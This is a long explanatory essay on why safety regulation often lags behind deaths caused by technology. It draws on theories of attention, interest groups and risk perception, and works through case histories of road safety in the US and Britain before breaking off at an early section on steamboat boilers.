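# How many deaths come before safety rules: the delay between harm from technology and its regulation

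## Measuring the delay between deaths and safety rules, and the theories that explain it

Safety regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and inspections that governments use to limit the harm machines, chemicals and industrial processes do to people. It usually comes after the hazard appears. Steam boilers, cars, coal smoke and asbestos all killed people for years, in some places for generations, before governments made effective rules for them. But some rules came within months of a single accident, and a few came before anyone had died. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have offered several explanations for this timing besides the obvious one, that governments act once enough people have died. In most of them, the number of deaths matters less than one might expect.

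If one machine kills about one person a week, each in a different town, and another kills fifty people in one city on one afternoon and nobody else that year, their yearly totals are nearly equal. Which machine would get a safety rule first, and would either rule come sooner if the machine had killed twice as many people? The same questions now come up about artificial intelligence. People who want stronger AI rules disagree over whether a "warning shot" (a harm or near miss short of catastrophe that might lead people to act against larger risks) would be enough to get those rules adopted.

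### Counting the dead

"Death toll" can mean several numbers. The *event toll* is the number of people that one accident or episode kills. The *running toll* is the number of deaths a technology has caused by a given date. The *known toll* is the number of deaths that decision-makers could attribute to the technology at the time.

A death adds to the running toll when it happens, but adds to the known toll only after *attribution*, the public or official finding that a particular technology caused it. If carbon monoxide from a heater kills someone and the doctor writes "heart failure" on the certificate, only the running toll rises. Later researchers may recover such deaths from old records, and histories of the subject then include their totals. Those totals are useful for measuring the damage, but they are a poor guide to what a minister was ignoring, because no minister had seen them.

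Deaths can also be *concentrated*, occurring together in one place within a short time, or *dispersed*, occurring singly over a wide area or many years. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) retells the standard example, which comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. An airliner crash kills more people at once than several scattered car accidents do, so aviation produces more events that draw political attention, even though flying is safer than driving.

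### Starting and stopping the clock

*Regulatory lag* is the time from a stated starting point to a binding rule. Both ends of that definition need some care.

A rule can be a statute, a technical standard or the enforcement of either, and years may separate them. A statute often only gives an agency the power to act. A technical standard specifies what a manufacturer should build. Engineering societies and trade bodies also write standards, which are voluntary until a law or a regulator adopts them. Enforcement means inspectors, recalls and fines, without which a firm may find it cheaper to ignore the standard. The simplest convention is to measure the delay up to the date a legislature or agency adopts the rule, and to count the wait for results separately.

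The starting point makes a much bigger difference. Consider an invented history of a gas heater for bedrooms:

- 1952: the heater kills its first user. The doctor blames heart failure.
- 1961: a medical journal publishes a study that traces forty deaths to the heater.
- 1968: one heater kills nineteen guests in a hotel. Newspapers cover the story for a week, and no law follows.
- March 1974: another kills twenty-three people in a hostel.
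- September 1974: the legislature passes an act that lets a ministry set standards for heaters.
- January 1976: the ministry requires a cut-off valve on every new heater.
- 1985: most of the old heaters have worn out, and yearly deaths have fallen by half.

Four different lags run through this one history.

| From | To | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First death (1952) | Good evidence (1961) | 9 years |
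| Good evidence (1961) | Law (September 1974) | 13 years |
| Triggering event (March 1974) | Law (September 1974) | 6 months |
| Law (September 1974) | Effect (1985) | 11 years |

The lag is twenty-two years if counted from the first death to the act, but six months if counted from the hostel accident. Both figures are correct, so someone can report the first to show that governments are slow or the second to show that disasters prompt regulation. The six-month figure also depends on counting the act as the rule, although manufacturers had nothing to comply with until the valve standard came out, twenty-two months after the accident.

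The death toll is just as hard to settle. Suppose researchers later put the running toll at 900 by the spring of 1974, while the ministry's own list had 140 names. The law could then be said to have followed 900 deaths, 140 or 23. The hotel accident makes 23 harder to defend, since nineteen deaths in 1968 brought no law and it is hard to believe that four more made the difference. Such accidents are also often missing from the record, because case histories tend to cover disasters that led to laws.

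The death toll before a rule also depends on how long the rule took. The heater killed about 41 people a year between 1952 and 1974, so each year of delay added about 41 deaths to the total. When deaths come at a steady rate, the total at the time of the rule is that rate multiplied by the lag. A huge total may therefore be a result of slow government, and citing it as the reason the government finally acted may reverse cause and effect. Comparing lags with yearly deaths instead of cumulative deaths avoids some of this problem.

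### Theories of attention

One group of theories starts from the fact that governments and voters can attend to only a few problems at a time. On this view, deaths affect regulation to the extent that they attract attention.

Anthony Downs gave the best-known version in a 1972 article on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology". *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists the five stages of his *issue-attention cycle*: a pre-problem stage; "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm"; a growing awareness of what real progress would cost; a gradual decline of interest; and a post-problem stage. In the pre-problem stage the harm already exists, and may be severe, but few people outside the affected group notice it. Simonpoli (2023) summarises the kinds of problem that Downs expected to go through the cycle: they harm a minority, they arise from arrangements that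 benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they hold the public's attention only if they are dramatic enough to compete as news.

Many technological hazards fit that description, since most users of a dangerous product enjoy it and come to no harm. Downs's account therefore implies that dispersed deaths can accumulate in the pre-problem stage almost indefinitely, and that public alarm depends more on a striking event than on the number of deaths. Once the alarm starts, lawmakers have limited time to act before the public learns how much a solution would cost.

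Downs did not make clear whether the public becomes aware of the costs before or after a law passes. Peters and Hogwood point out that if awareness comes first, nothing survives the loss of interest. If the law comes first, an agency already exists and will remain after the public gets bored. They looked for the cycle in 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67 percent of the activity fell in the 1970s and the first years of the 1980s. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after a peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. So attention fades but leaves some institutions behind, as Downs had suggested. The study does not cover deaths and measures activity by decade, so it cannot show what sets off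 public alarm or how long it lasts.

Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes what else has to be in place when a problem gains attention. He interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington, and came to see policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The *problem stream* contains the conditions that people want the government to fix. The *policy stream* contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier and for other reasons. The *politics stream* consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics make a new law possible. Somebody still has to join the three, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs.

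Deaths enter Kingdon's scheme through the problem stream. They can be an indicator, a statistic that climbs until officials notice, or a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible harm that brings an issue to the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. Neither is enough alone. Kingdon wrote that focusing events need an accompaniment, and Birkland's account of the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001 illustrates this. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, though the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004. Many of the act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. This timing is what one would expect if legislators reach for proposals that already exist.

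Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and even the personal experiences of politicians. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed it to something researchers could measure. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm to a particular area or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because officials and an industry can manage a problem quietly if they learn of it first, but not if the public learns of it when they do.

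Birkland, in *After Disaster*, applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare set out a model in which the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many voices join the discussion, and the tone of attitudes towards existing policy. Deaths are in there, then, but they share one of five variables with property damage. (The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland's explanation is that there is more politics in earthquakes.)

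COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by the time DeLeo and colleagues published, but they argue that it does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. It still profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press. Slow harms seem to reach the agenda through indicators rather than focusing events, but when the indicators rise fast enough, the two routes are hard to tell apart.

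Repetition may matter more than the size of any one disaster. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan which found that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience with a problem rather than after single events. Kingdon noticed something similar in his transportation interviews, where all the mentions of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. A second crash soon after the first can make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. This explanation differs from the idea that governments respond to the running death toll, because it depends on how close together the accidents are.

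The weak point of the focusing-event literature is that nobody can identify such an event in advance. Birkland acknowledges this, calling his theory "entirely retrodictive", because researchers judge how focal an event was by what happens afterwards, over about two years. The claim that focusing events lead to policy change therefore risks being true by definition. Birkland's word "potential" partly solves this problem, because it lets researchers list events by their features and then count how many led to no policy change. DeLeo and colleagues note that many lead to none.

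### Who pays and who organises

In attention theories, the limiting factor is the public's interest. Economists and political scientists who study interest groups start instead from the premise that even people who are paying attention may have no reason to act.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten manufacturers $10 million and save 100 lives a year among 50 million users. Each manufacturer has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. Each user faces a yearly risk of one in 500,000 and would benefit from the rule whether or not they campaigned for it, so the users don't organise, although together they have far more at stake than the manufacturers. If the deaths double, each user's risk rises to one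 in 250,000, which is still too small to make campaigning worthwhile. On Olson's logic, even a large increase in deaths spread across many users may not increase organised pressure.

A disaster in one town leaves behind a small group of bereaved families who know one another and have a great deal at stake. Olson did not use this example, but these families are the kind of group he expected to organise. Future victims of a dispersed hazard cannot do the same, because they do not know that they will be victims.

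In the 1960s and 1970s the United States passed a good many laws that imposed heavy costs on a few firms for the benefit of everybody, though Olson's logic implies that such laws should hardly ever pass. James Q. Wilson tried to explain them in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by sorting policies according to who bears the burden and who benefits. When the burden falls on a few firms and the whole public benefits, as is usual with product safety and pollution, he expected the firms to win unless a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis to rouse an unorganised public and put the industry on the defensive. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics. In another of his categories, a rule burdens and benefits nearly everyone, as a speed limit does, and the fight is mostly over public opinion. In a third, an industry itself stands to gain, perhaps because a rule would reassure frightened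 customers or shut out cheap competitors. It may then ask for regulation, and the rule can come quickly, after few deaths.

Olson's theory thus explains well why delays are long, and Wilson's explains well why they end. In both theories, the number of deaths matters less than how costs are distributed.

Delay also helps opponents of a rule. Birkland observes that groups in favour of change try to attach their proposal to an event while the policy window is open, and that their opponents can try to slow things down until the debate has moved from alarm to expense. This tactic relies on the shift that Downs's cycle describes.

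### Accidents as news about the future

Psychologists who study risk object to counting deaths for a different reason, which is that people use an accident as information. In "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which ordinary people had rated dozens of hazards. Two clusters of qualities explained much of the pattern in their answers: dread (whether a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal) and unfamiliarity (whether it seems new, unobservable and poorly understood by science). Slovic argued that an accident in a dreaded and unfamiliar system has high *signal value*, meaning that it suggests the technology is poorly understood and that worse may follow. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or in a genetics laboratory can therefore have enormous consequences even if nobody dies, while a train wreck that kills many people can cause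 little disturbance beyond their families and friends because the dangers of trains are already familiar.

Slovic had taken this further in 1984, with Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. Analysts at the time were proposing formulas in which the social cost of an accident rose with some power of the number of deaths. The three psychologists argued against using *any* function of the number of deaths to guide policy, partly because so much of an accident's impact comes from what it signals about future trouble.

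Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large social and economic effects. They argued that news organisations, agencies and social groups amplify some signals about risk and weaken others. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, describes a more concrete route from accidents to legislatures, based on the New York blackouts of 1965 and 1977, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India. All five led to the disclosure of information about how these systems worked and who controlled them, and citizens used such information to press for safety. The leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people and the accident at Three Mile Island killed none, so the amount of information disclosed after an accident need not rise with the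 number of deaths.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein gave a less flattering account of public alarm in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a few people voice a fear, others find the danger easier to imagine and take it more seriously. Some repeat the fear because they now believe it, and some because they do not want to seem callous. Each repetition makes the next more likely. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process can start it deliberately. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped to produce a costly federal clean-up law, although the evidence of harm to health was thin.

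Slovic's account and Kuran and Sunstein's can both explain a strong reaction to few deaths, but they disagree about whether the reaction makes sense. If an accident shows that the engineers' estimates were wrong, it is reasonable to worry more than the death toll alone would justify. Kuran and Sunstein think that many cascades contain little such information, and they wanted to protect regulators from them. Slovic's signal value depends on qualities of a technology that a survey can measure before anything goes wrong, so similar accidents should get similar reactions. Cascades depend on chance and on promoters, so one accident could lead to a statute while a nearly identical one gets no response.

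### Four hypotheses

These theories, together with the simple idea that deaths drive rules, reduce to four competing predictions about the historical record.

| Hypothesis | What the record should show | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response is proportional to deaths | More deaths bring faster or stronger rules, at every level | Lags that do not shrink as yearly deaths rise |
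| Response comes above a threshold | Little happens below some toll, and rules follow reliably above it | Rules after a handful of deaths, or none after very many |
| Response follows signal value | Fast rules after accidents in unfamiliar and dreaded technologies, even with few deaths | Familiar hazards that get rules just as fast at the same toll |
| Response needs a ready proposal | Rules follow accidents where a draft already existed | Laws that drafters began from nothing after an accident and passed within months |

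The proportional and threshold hypotheses are hard to tell apart. If each death, whatever the technology, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing on a rule, rules would arrive after a thousand deaths on average, just as they would with a fixed threshold of a thousand. With the fixed threshold, every technology would get its rule at the same point. With the one-in-a-thousand chance, about a tenth of technologies would have their rule by the 105th death, and another tenth would still have none after 2,300. But a threshold that varied between countries and decades could produce a similar spread, so telling the hypotheses apart would take many cases and good counts. Both also predict that a rule should take about a year to arrive for a technology that kills a thousand people a year and about a century for one that kills ten a year, which is easier to check.

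The four theories are also compatible. Deaths might determine which problems specialists draft proposals for, while an accident with high signal value determines when a legislature takes up a draft. The death toll would then help cause the rule but would be no use in predicting its date.

The signal-value and ready-proposal hypotheses are both easy to confirm after the fact. Almost any accident that led to a law can seem in retrospect to have had high signal value, and a historian who searches long enough can find a forgotten memo that anticipated almost any statute. To make the hypotheses testable, researchers have to judge signal value from the features of a technology or from surveys made before the accident. They also have to count a proposal as ready only if someone had introduced the bill or published the draft standard before the deaths occurred.

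## Road deaths and the rules for cars and drivers

Cars have killed more people than almost any other machine. Officials have rarely lacked a close count of the dead, because a road death usually leaves a police report and a damaged vehicle. Federal standards for American cars still took sixty-seven years, so the number of deaths alone does not explain when governments make rules. Historians usually name Henry Bliss, hit by an electric taxi in New York in September 1899, as the first person killed by a car in the United States. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law in September 1966.

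The yearly death counts in the table come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), and the running totals are sums of those counts.

| Year | Deaths that year | Running toll since 1900 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1906 | 338 | 1,048 | 27.3 | Many states already limit city speeds |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 122,309 | 21.0 | Cincinnati votes on mechanical speed limiters |
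| 1946 | 31,874 | 792,456 | 9.4 | President Truman holds a road safety conference |
| 1954 | 33,890 | 1,059,333 | 6.0 | President Eisenhower calls road deaths a national problem |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 1,315,156 | 4.9 | Death rate per mile reaches a low, then starts to rise |
| 1965 | 47,089 | 1,488,593 | 5.3 | Senate hearings begin; Ralph Nader publishes his book |

### Blaming the car, then the pedestrian

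Rules about driving came earlier than rules about cars. By 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour, according to the historian Peter Norton in *Street Rivals* (2007). Road deaths to that point totalled about a thousand. But police could hardly enforce such low limits, and by the early 1920s many city people wanted cars to have built-in speed limits. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The local motor trade paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Had voters approved it, Cincinnati would have had a binding rule on car design forty-three years before Congress acted. Olson's theory of organised interests explains who won, but it does less well with the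 petition, since it predicts that people who face a small, dispersed risk will not organise.

The petition came at a time of public anger. Cars killed about 200,000 Americans in the 1920s, and roughly three in four of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. Judges and juries mostly sided with people on foot. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York traffic judge who declared in 1923 that "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all."

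The motor trade responded by drawing attention to people's behaviour instead of cars. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity could bring "almost unbearable restrictions", and wanted people to accept that streets were for vehicles. One tool was the word "jaywalker", which originally meant a country bumpkin who did not know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse, New York, in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit had shouted it at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. Boy Scouts later handed out cards explaining the offence, and a clown in a New York safety parade let a slow Model T bump him repeatedly.

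*Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) finds that by 1930 most people accepted that streets were mainly for motor traffic. Yearly deaths had more than doubled since 1920, and everyone still knew how many people had died. In Norton's account, the car's reputation recovered less because it killed fewer people than because blame had shifted towards careless drivers and pedestrians in the wrong place.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaigns achieved. Norton's evidence, mostly newspapers, trade journals and letters to editors, shows clearly what the motor trade wanted and how the language changed. But the number of registered vehicles nearly tripled during the decade, and people who drive may come to see the street differently even without a campaign. Norton counters that most city families still had no car.

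### Thirty years of better driving

The new attribution lasted for more than three decades. The annual toll hardly changed in peacetime, with 37,819 deaths in 1937 and 36,285 in 1961. Presidents repeatedly called it intolerable. Truman told his 1946 conference that nobody could expect Washington to "stand idly by" if the deaths went unchecked, according to a history by the Federal Highway Administration. In a June 1951 speech, he said that the total since 1900 would pass a million that year (Truman Library, 1951). The Highway Administration's series does not reach a million until 1953, so he presumably used a broader count. Eisenhower said in 1954 that an activity that took 38,000 American lives in a year was a problem "of the first importance". According to another Federal Highway Administration history, his administration's response included a day in December when drivers nationwide were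 meant to have no accidents.

These speeches are hard to reconcile with the idea that a threshold number of deaths triggers regulation. A million deaths was an especially memorable threshold, and a president drew attention to it in advance, but fifteen years passed before any federal rule on car design followed.

The deaths were also scattered. *Time*, reporting on Truman's conference, described the toll as mounting "four here, two there". *Sports Illustrated*, in *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (1962), noted that more than 100 people died on the roads each day, more than in any single-plane accident in history except one. The death rate per mile was falling, which let safety officials describe those years as progress. *Time* reported in the 1950s that the National Safety Council's leading traffic expert considered the car safer than the road and the road safer than the driver, a view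 that made better drivers the obvious remedy.

To learn why crashes killed people, Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash in the First World War, studied people who had fallen fifty feet or more and lived. He concluded in 1942 that the body can withstand enormous forces if whatever it hits spreads them out. In the 1950s his colleagues at Cornell University applied this to cars, using police and medical reports to identify what injured the occupants: steering columns, hard dashboards, and doors that flew open and let people fall out. The design of the car affected who survived a crash, even if driver error had caused it. In 1956 Ford sold a car with several protective features. According to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), the industry stopped advertising safety when the car sold badly.

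The regulatory lag was twenty-four years measured from DeHaven's paper and ten years measured from the Ford. In 1959 Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, each published an article arguing that manufacturers already knew how to build safer cars. Annual deaths were then about the same as when Eisenhower spoke, and neither article led to a law.

### What changed in 1965 and 1966

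Deaths per mile rose in 1962, 1963 and 1964, the first time since 1909 that they had risen three years in a row. Annual deaths were 30 percent higher in 1965 than in 1961. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) quotes the head of the National Safety Council warning of "a critical turning point". These increases made it difficult to present the old policy as slow progress. So the death toll did matter, as the kind of worsening indicator that Kingdon described, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because deaths had risen faster in the 1920s.

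A proposal was also ready. In August 1964, Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, had obtained a law that required the federal government to buy only cars that met safety standards. The purchasing agency published its list of seventeen items in June 1965, including padded dashboards, stronger door latches and steering columns that absorbed an impact. Anyone who wanted federal rules for all cars could use the list as a draft, so it meets even a strict test of a ready proposal. Roberts was no longer in Congress to use it, having lost his seat in the November 1964 election, which also gave the Democrats their largest House majority since 1936.

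Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. That November Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for putting style and profit ahead of safety. It singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said tended to go out of control and roll over. Nader told the Senate in February 1966 that even drunk or inattentive drivers deserved a "second line of defense", as did the people they hit. His central argument was that safer cars would provide this protection more reliably than any attempt to perfect drivers.

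Shortly before the book came out, General Motors hired investigators to find something to discredit its author. They asked his friends and relatives about his politics, his sex life and whether he was anti-Semitic. In February two men followed him into a Senate office building. When the staff director of Ribicoff's subcommittee heard, he told the senator that "a strong auto safety bill has been passed", although neither chamber had yet voted. General Motors admitted to an investigation on March 9, and on March 22 its president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing. Sales of the book rose sharply. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0 in June, the House passed its version with no votes against in August, and President Johnson signed the act on September 9.

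The regulatory lag from the televised apology to the act was under six months, and the triggering event had killed nobody.

Some law would probably have passed without the scandal, because Johnson had sent Congress his own bill on March 2, a week before General Motors admitted anything. But that bill would only have allowed the government to set standards. Ribicoff wanted to require it to do so, and Congress agreed, with a deadline of January 31, 1967, for the first standards. According to the University of Delaware Library's history of the bill, the final act was much stricter than the administration's draft. The surveillance is the most plausible explanation for the added strictness.

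Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics, which involves a skilled advocate and a scandal, fits the episode almost perfectly. This is weak support for his theory, because he had auto safety in mind when he wrote it. The threshold hypothesis explains little here, since about one and a half million people had died before regulation came.

In his *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (LBJ Library, 1966), Johnson compared the 29 American servicemen killed in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend with the 614 people killed on the roads. He also said he had told the Senate ten years earlier that the road toll demanded prompt action.

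### From a standard to a safer fleet

The first standards applied to 1968 models. About 101 million vehicles were on American roads that year, and buyers replaced roughly a tenth of them annually, so it took about five years for half the fleet to meet the new rules. The benefit came a little faster because people drive new cars more than old ones. Deaths kept rising, to 55,600 in 1972, so the act would have looked like a failure to anyone who judged it by the first five years of death counts. Deaths did not fall below their 1966 level until 1974, when an oil shortage and lower speed limits slowed drivers down.

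In *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (2004), Leonard Evans, a traffic researcher who spent most of his career at General Motors, finds no drop in deaths per vehicle that coincides with the 1966 vehicle safety act. He adds that deaths per mile fell at least as fast before the act. Federal data support this, showing a fall of 75 percent between 1921 and 1956 and 73 percent between 1966 and 2001. By his figures, the United States had the lowest rate of deaths per vehicle in the world before the mid-1960s but ranked sixteenth by 2002. Evans blames Nader and his allies for concentrating on vehicles when, he argues, changing driver behaviour would have saved more people.

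The comparison with other countries is a serious objection. The lack of a sudden drop in deaths is a weaker one, because a standard that reaches a tenth of the fleet each year should reduce deaths gradually. Researchers also disagree about how many people the standards have saved. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports that another expert considered the headline estimate far too high.

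Safety standards soon became harder to make. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 paper by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 act, changed its approach. Until 1974 the agency mostly wrote rules, some of which required technology that manufacturers had no plans to install. The industry challenged rules in court before they took effect, and often won. The courts readily upheld recalls of defective cars, so NHTSA shifted its effort to those, although Mashaw and Harfst find that recalls had no demonstrable effect on overall safety. They call 1987 to 2002 an "Ice Age" of rulemaking. Since then NHTSA has mainly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting to many cars, and has relied more on voluntary agreements and non-binding guidance, including for self-driving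 cars.

Airbags show how much delay this could cause. The agency first proposed requiring them, or something equivalent, in 1969, but they did not become compulsory in every new car until the 1998 models. Older cars then had to be replaced, which now happens more slowly, since the average American car is more than twelve years old, compared with less than six in 1970. About 40,000 people or more died on the roads each year throughout the Ice Age, so a high and well-known death toll did not keep rulemaking going, just as it had not started it.

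### Two hundred deaths and one tyre

Congress did act quickly in 2000, after a relatively small number of deaths. That August, the tyre maker Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, many of them on Ford sport utility vehicles, because the tread could peel off at high speed in hot weather and cause the vehicle to roll over. *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009* (Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues, 2018) puts the deaths at between 150 and 300, with NHTSA's most likely figure at 197. Road crashes in the United States killed that many people every two days. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law twelve weeks after the recall. It required manufacturers to report early signs of defects to NHTSA, including recalls abroad, and ordered the agency to update its tyre standards and require a warning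 light for low tyre pressure.

The lag is twelve weeks only if it is counted from the recall. In July 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 tread failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Meanwhile, Ford had begun replacing tyres in other countries. Counted from the analyst's message, the lag was over two years, which is still short by the standards of car safety.

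The tyre deaths were as dispersed as any other road deaths, occurring one vehicle at a time on hot highways in different states, but they were easy to attribute. All of them were traced to the same few products from the same two companies. Evidence that the companies had known about the problem made it a scandal in Congress as well as a product defect. Nor could the drivers be blamed, as they can in an ordinary crash, because they had merely bought the wrong tyres. If this reading is right, dispersed deaths can lead to a rule quickly once they are traced to a common cause.

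Waycaster and colleagues see a similar pattern across American transport. For 2002 to 2009, they divided the cost of new federal safety rules for each mode of travel by the number of deaths in that mode, and got about $150,000 per death for private cars, $31 million for airlines and $69 million for buses. They suggest that people demand more safety when somebody else is in control. The measure exaggerates the contrast, though, because it counts only the deaths that still occurred. If rules have already made a mode very safe, even modest spending produces a high figure per death.

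### Driving tests, breath tests and seat belts

Britain regulated drivers well before it did much about cars, and the timing of its rules followed the death toll only loosely. In 1930, when about 7,300 people died on the roads, Parliament abolished the 20-mile-per-hour speed limit for cars, which motorists ignored. In 1934, when deaths were almost exactly the same, Parliament approved a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas and a compulsory test for new drivers. Both took effect in 1935.

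Britain introduced the breath test in October 1967, the year after road deaths reached 7,985, a peacetime record. By then officials also had a large study, published in 1964 by researchers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, which helped them choose a legal alcohol limit. It compared drivers in crashes with other drivers on the same roads and showed how steeply the risk of a crash rose with the amount of alcohol in the blood.

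Seat belts allow a closer comparison, because several places adopted the same rule at very different times. In December 1970, Victoria, Australia, became the first jurisdiction to require drivers and passengers to wear them. A parliamentary committee had already recommended the rule, and in November a Melbourne newspaper, the *Sun News-Pictorial*, had begun a campaign under the slogan "Declare War on 1034", the number of people who had died on Victoria's roads in 1969. This is a rare case in which the focusing event was a year's death toll rather than a single accident.

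Britain did not require people in front seats to wear seat belts until January 1983, after Parliament had rejected or run out of time for several bills. Opponents mainly argued that a requirement would infringe personal liberty. By then about 5,900 people were dying on British roads each year, a quarter fewer than in 1966. New York became the first American state to require seat belt use in 1984, when the United States had about 44,000 road deaths a year. Britain acted first despite having far fewer deaths, so the absolute number of deaths does not explain the order in which the two places acted.

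Adjusting for population changes the comparison somewhat. Victoria had about 31 road deaths per 100,000 people in 1970, the United States about 19 in 1984 and Britain fewer than 11 in 1982. Victoria, with the highest rate, acted first, but Britain, with the lowest, acted before any American state. The proportional hypothesis therefore matches only part of the order, even when adjusted for population.

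### A lag measured in income

A larger comparison is available for deaths, though not for laws. The economists Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, a World Bank working paper that a journal published in 2005, studied 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They started from an identity:

deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

As a country gets richer, people buy more vehicles, but each vehicle kills fewer people. Suppose that when income grows 10 percent, vehicles per person rise 12 percent and deaths per vehicle fall 9 percent. Deaths per person then rise about 2 percent. If the same income growth later raises vehicles per person by only 8 percent and cuts deaths per vehicle by 10 percent, deaths per person fall about 3 percent. Deaths per person peak somewhere between these two stages.

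To find the peak, they estimated equations of this form:

ln(*F/P*)<sub>it</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *G*(*t*) + *f*(ln *Y*<sub>it</sub>) + error

Here *F/P* is the number of road deaths per 10,000 people in country *i* and year *t*, *Y* is income per person, *G* is a trend over time, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is a constant for each country. In Kopits and Cropper's preferred version, *f* is a chain of straight segments, so the data determine where the curve bends. The death rate began to fall at about $6,100 per person (in 1985 international dollars) assuming one time trend for all countries, and at about $8,600 assuming a separate trend for each region. They put more weight on the higher figure. Resources' *Traffic Death Around the World* describes that figure as roughly the income of most European countries in the early 1970s.

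In this model, the lag ends when a country reaches a certain income, regardless of how many people have died by then. If one country's roads are twice as deadly as another's at every income level, its constant is higher, which raises its whole curve but leaves the peak at the same income. A country that starts at $4,300 per person takes 35 years to reach the peak at $8,600 if income grows 2 percent a year, and about 10 years if it grows 7 percent. The slow-growing country could have several times as many road deaths before it reaches the peak.

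But that follows from how Kopits and Cropper set up their equations, and they did not test whether a higher toll makes a country reach the turning point sooner. They also measured deaths rather than laws. Some of the fall in deaths per vehicle happens because people who used to walk now ride in cars, where they are less likely to die in a crash. And many rich countries adopted seat-belt laws in the decade they passed the turning point, so it is hard to separate the effect of income from that of regulation.

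Kopits and Cropper forecast that world road deaths would grow to 1.2 million in 2020, falling in rich countries but rising steeply in South Asia and Africa. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2021 is 1.19 million. The match is partly luck, because the organisation's estimate for 2010 was already 1.25 million, well above the 957,000 that Kopits and Cropper had predicted for that year. About nine in ten of these deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. Their governments did not have to wait for new research or campaigns, because the evidence on belts, alcohol and speed is decades old and they could copy other countries' laws. Yet in its 2023 report the organisation counted only six countries whose laws met its recommended standard on all of speed, drink-driving, helmets, seat belts and child restraints.

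## Mines, boilers, factories and chemical plants

Most road deaths happen one or two at a time, but an accident involving a boiler, mine or factory can kill hundreds of people within minutes on one owner's property. If governments respond more to accidents that kill many people at once than to scattered deaths, that pattern should be visible in their responses to industrial accidents.

### Steamboats

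American steamboats killed people for twenty-two years before Congress passed its first safety law. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion to June 1816, near Marietta, Ohio. The next year, a panel consulted by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers under pressure and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, and Congress took up both ideas thirty-five years later.

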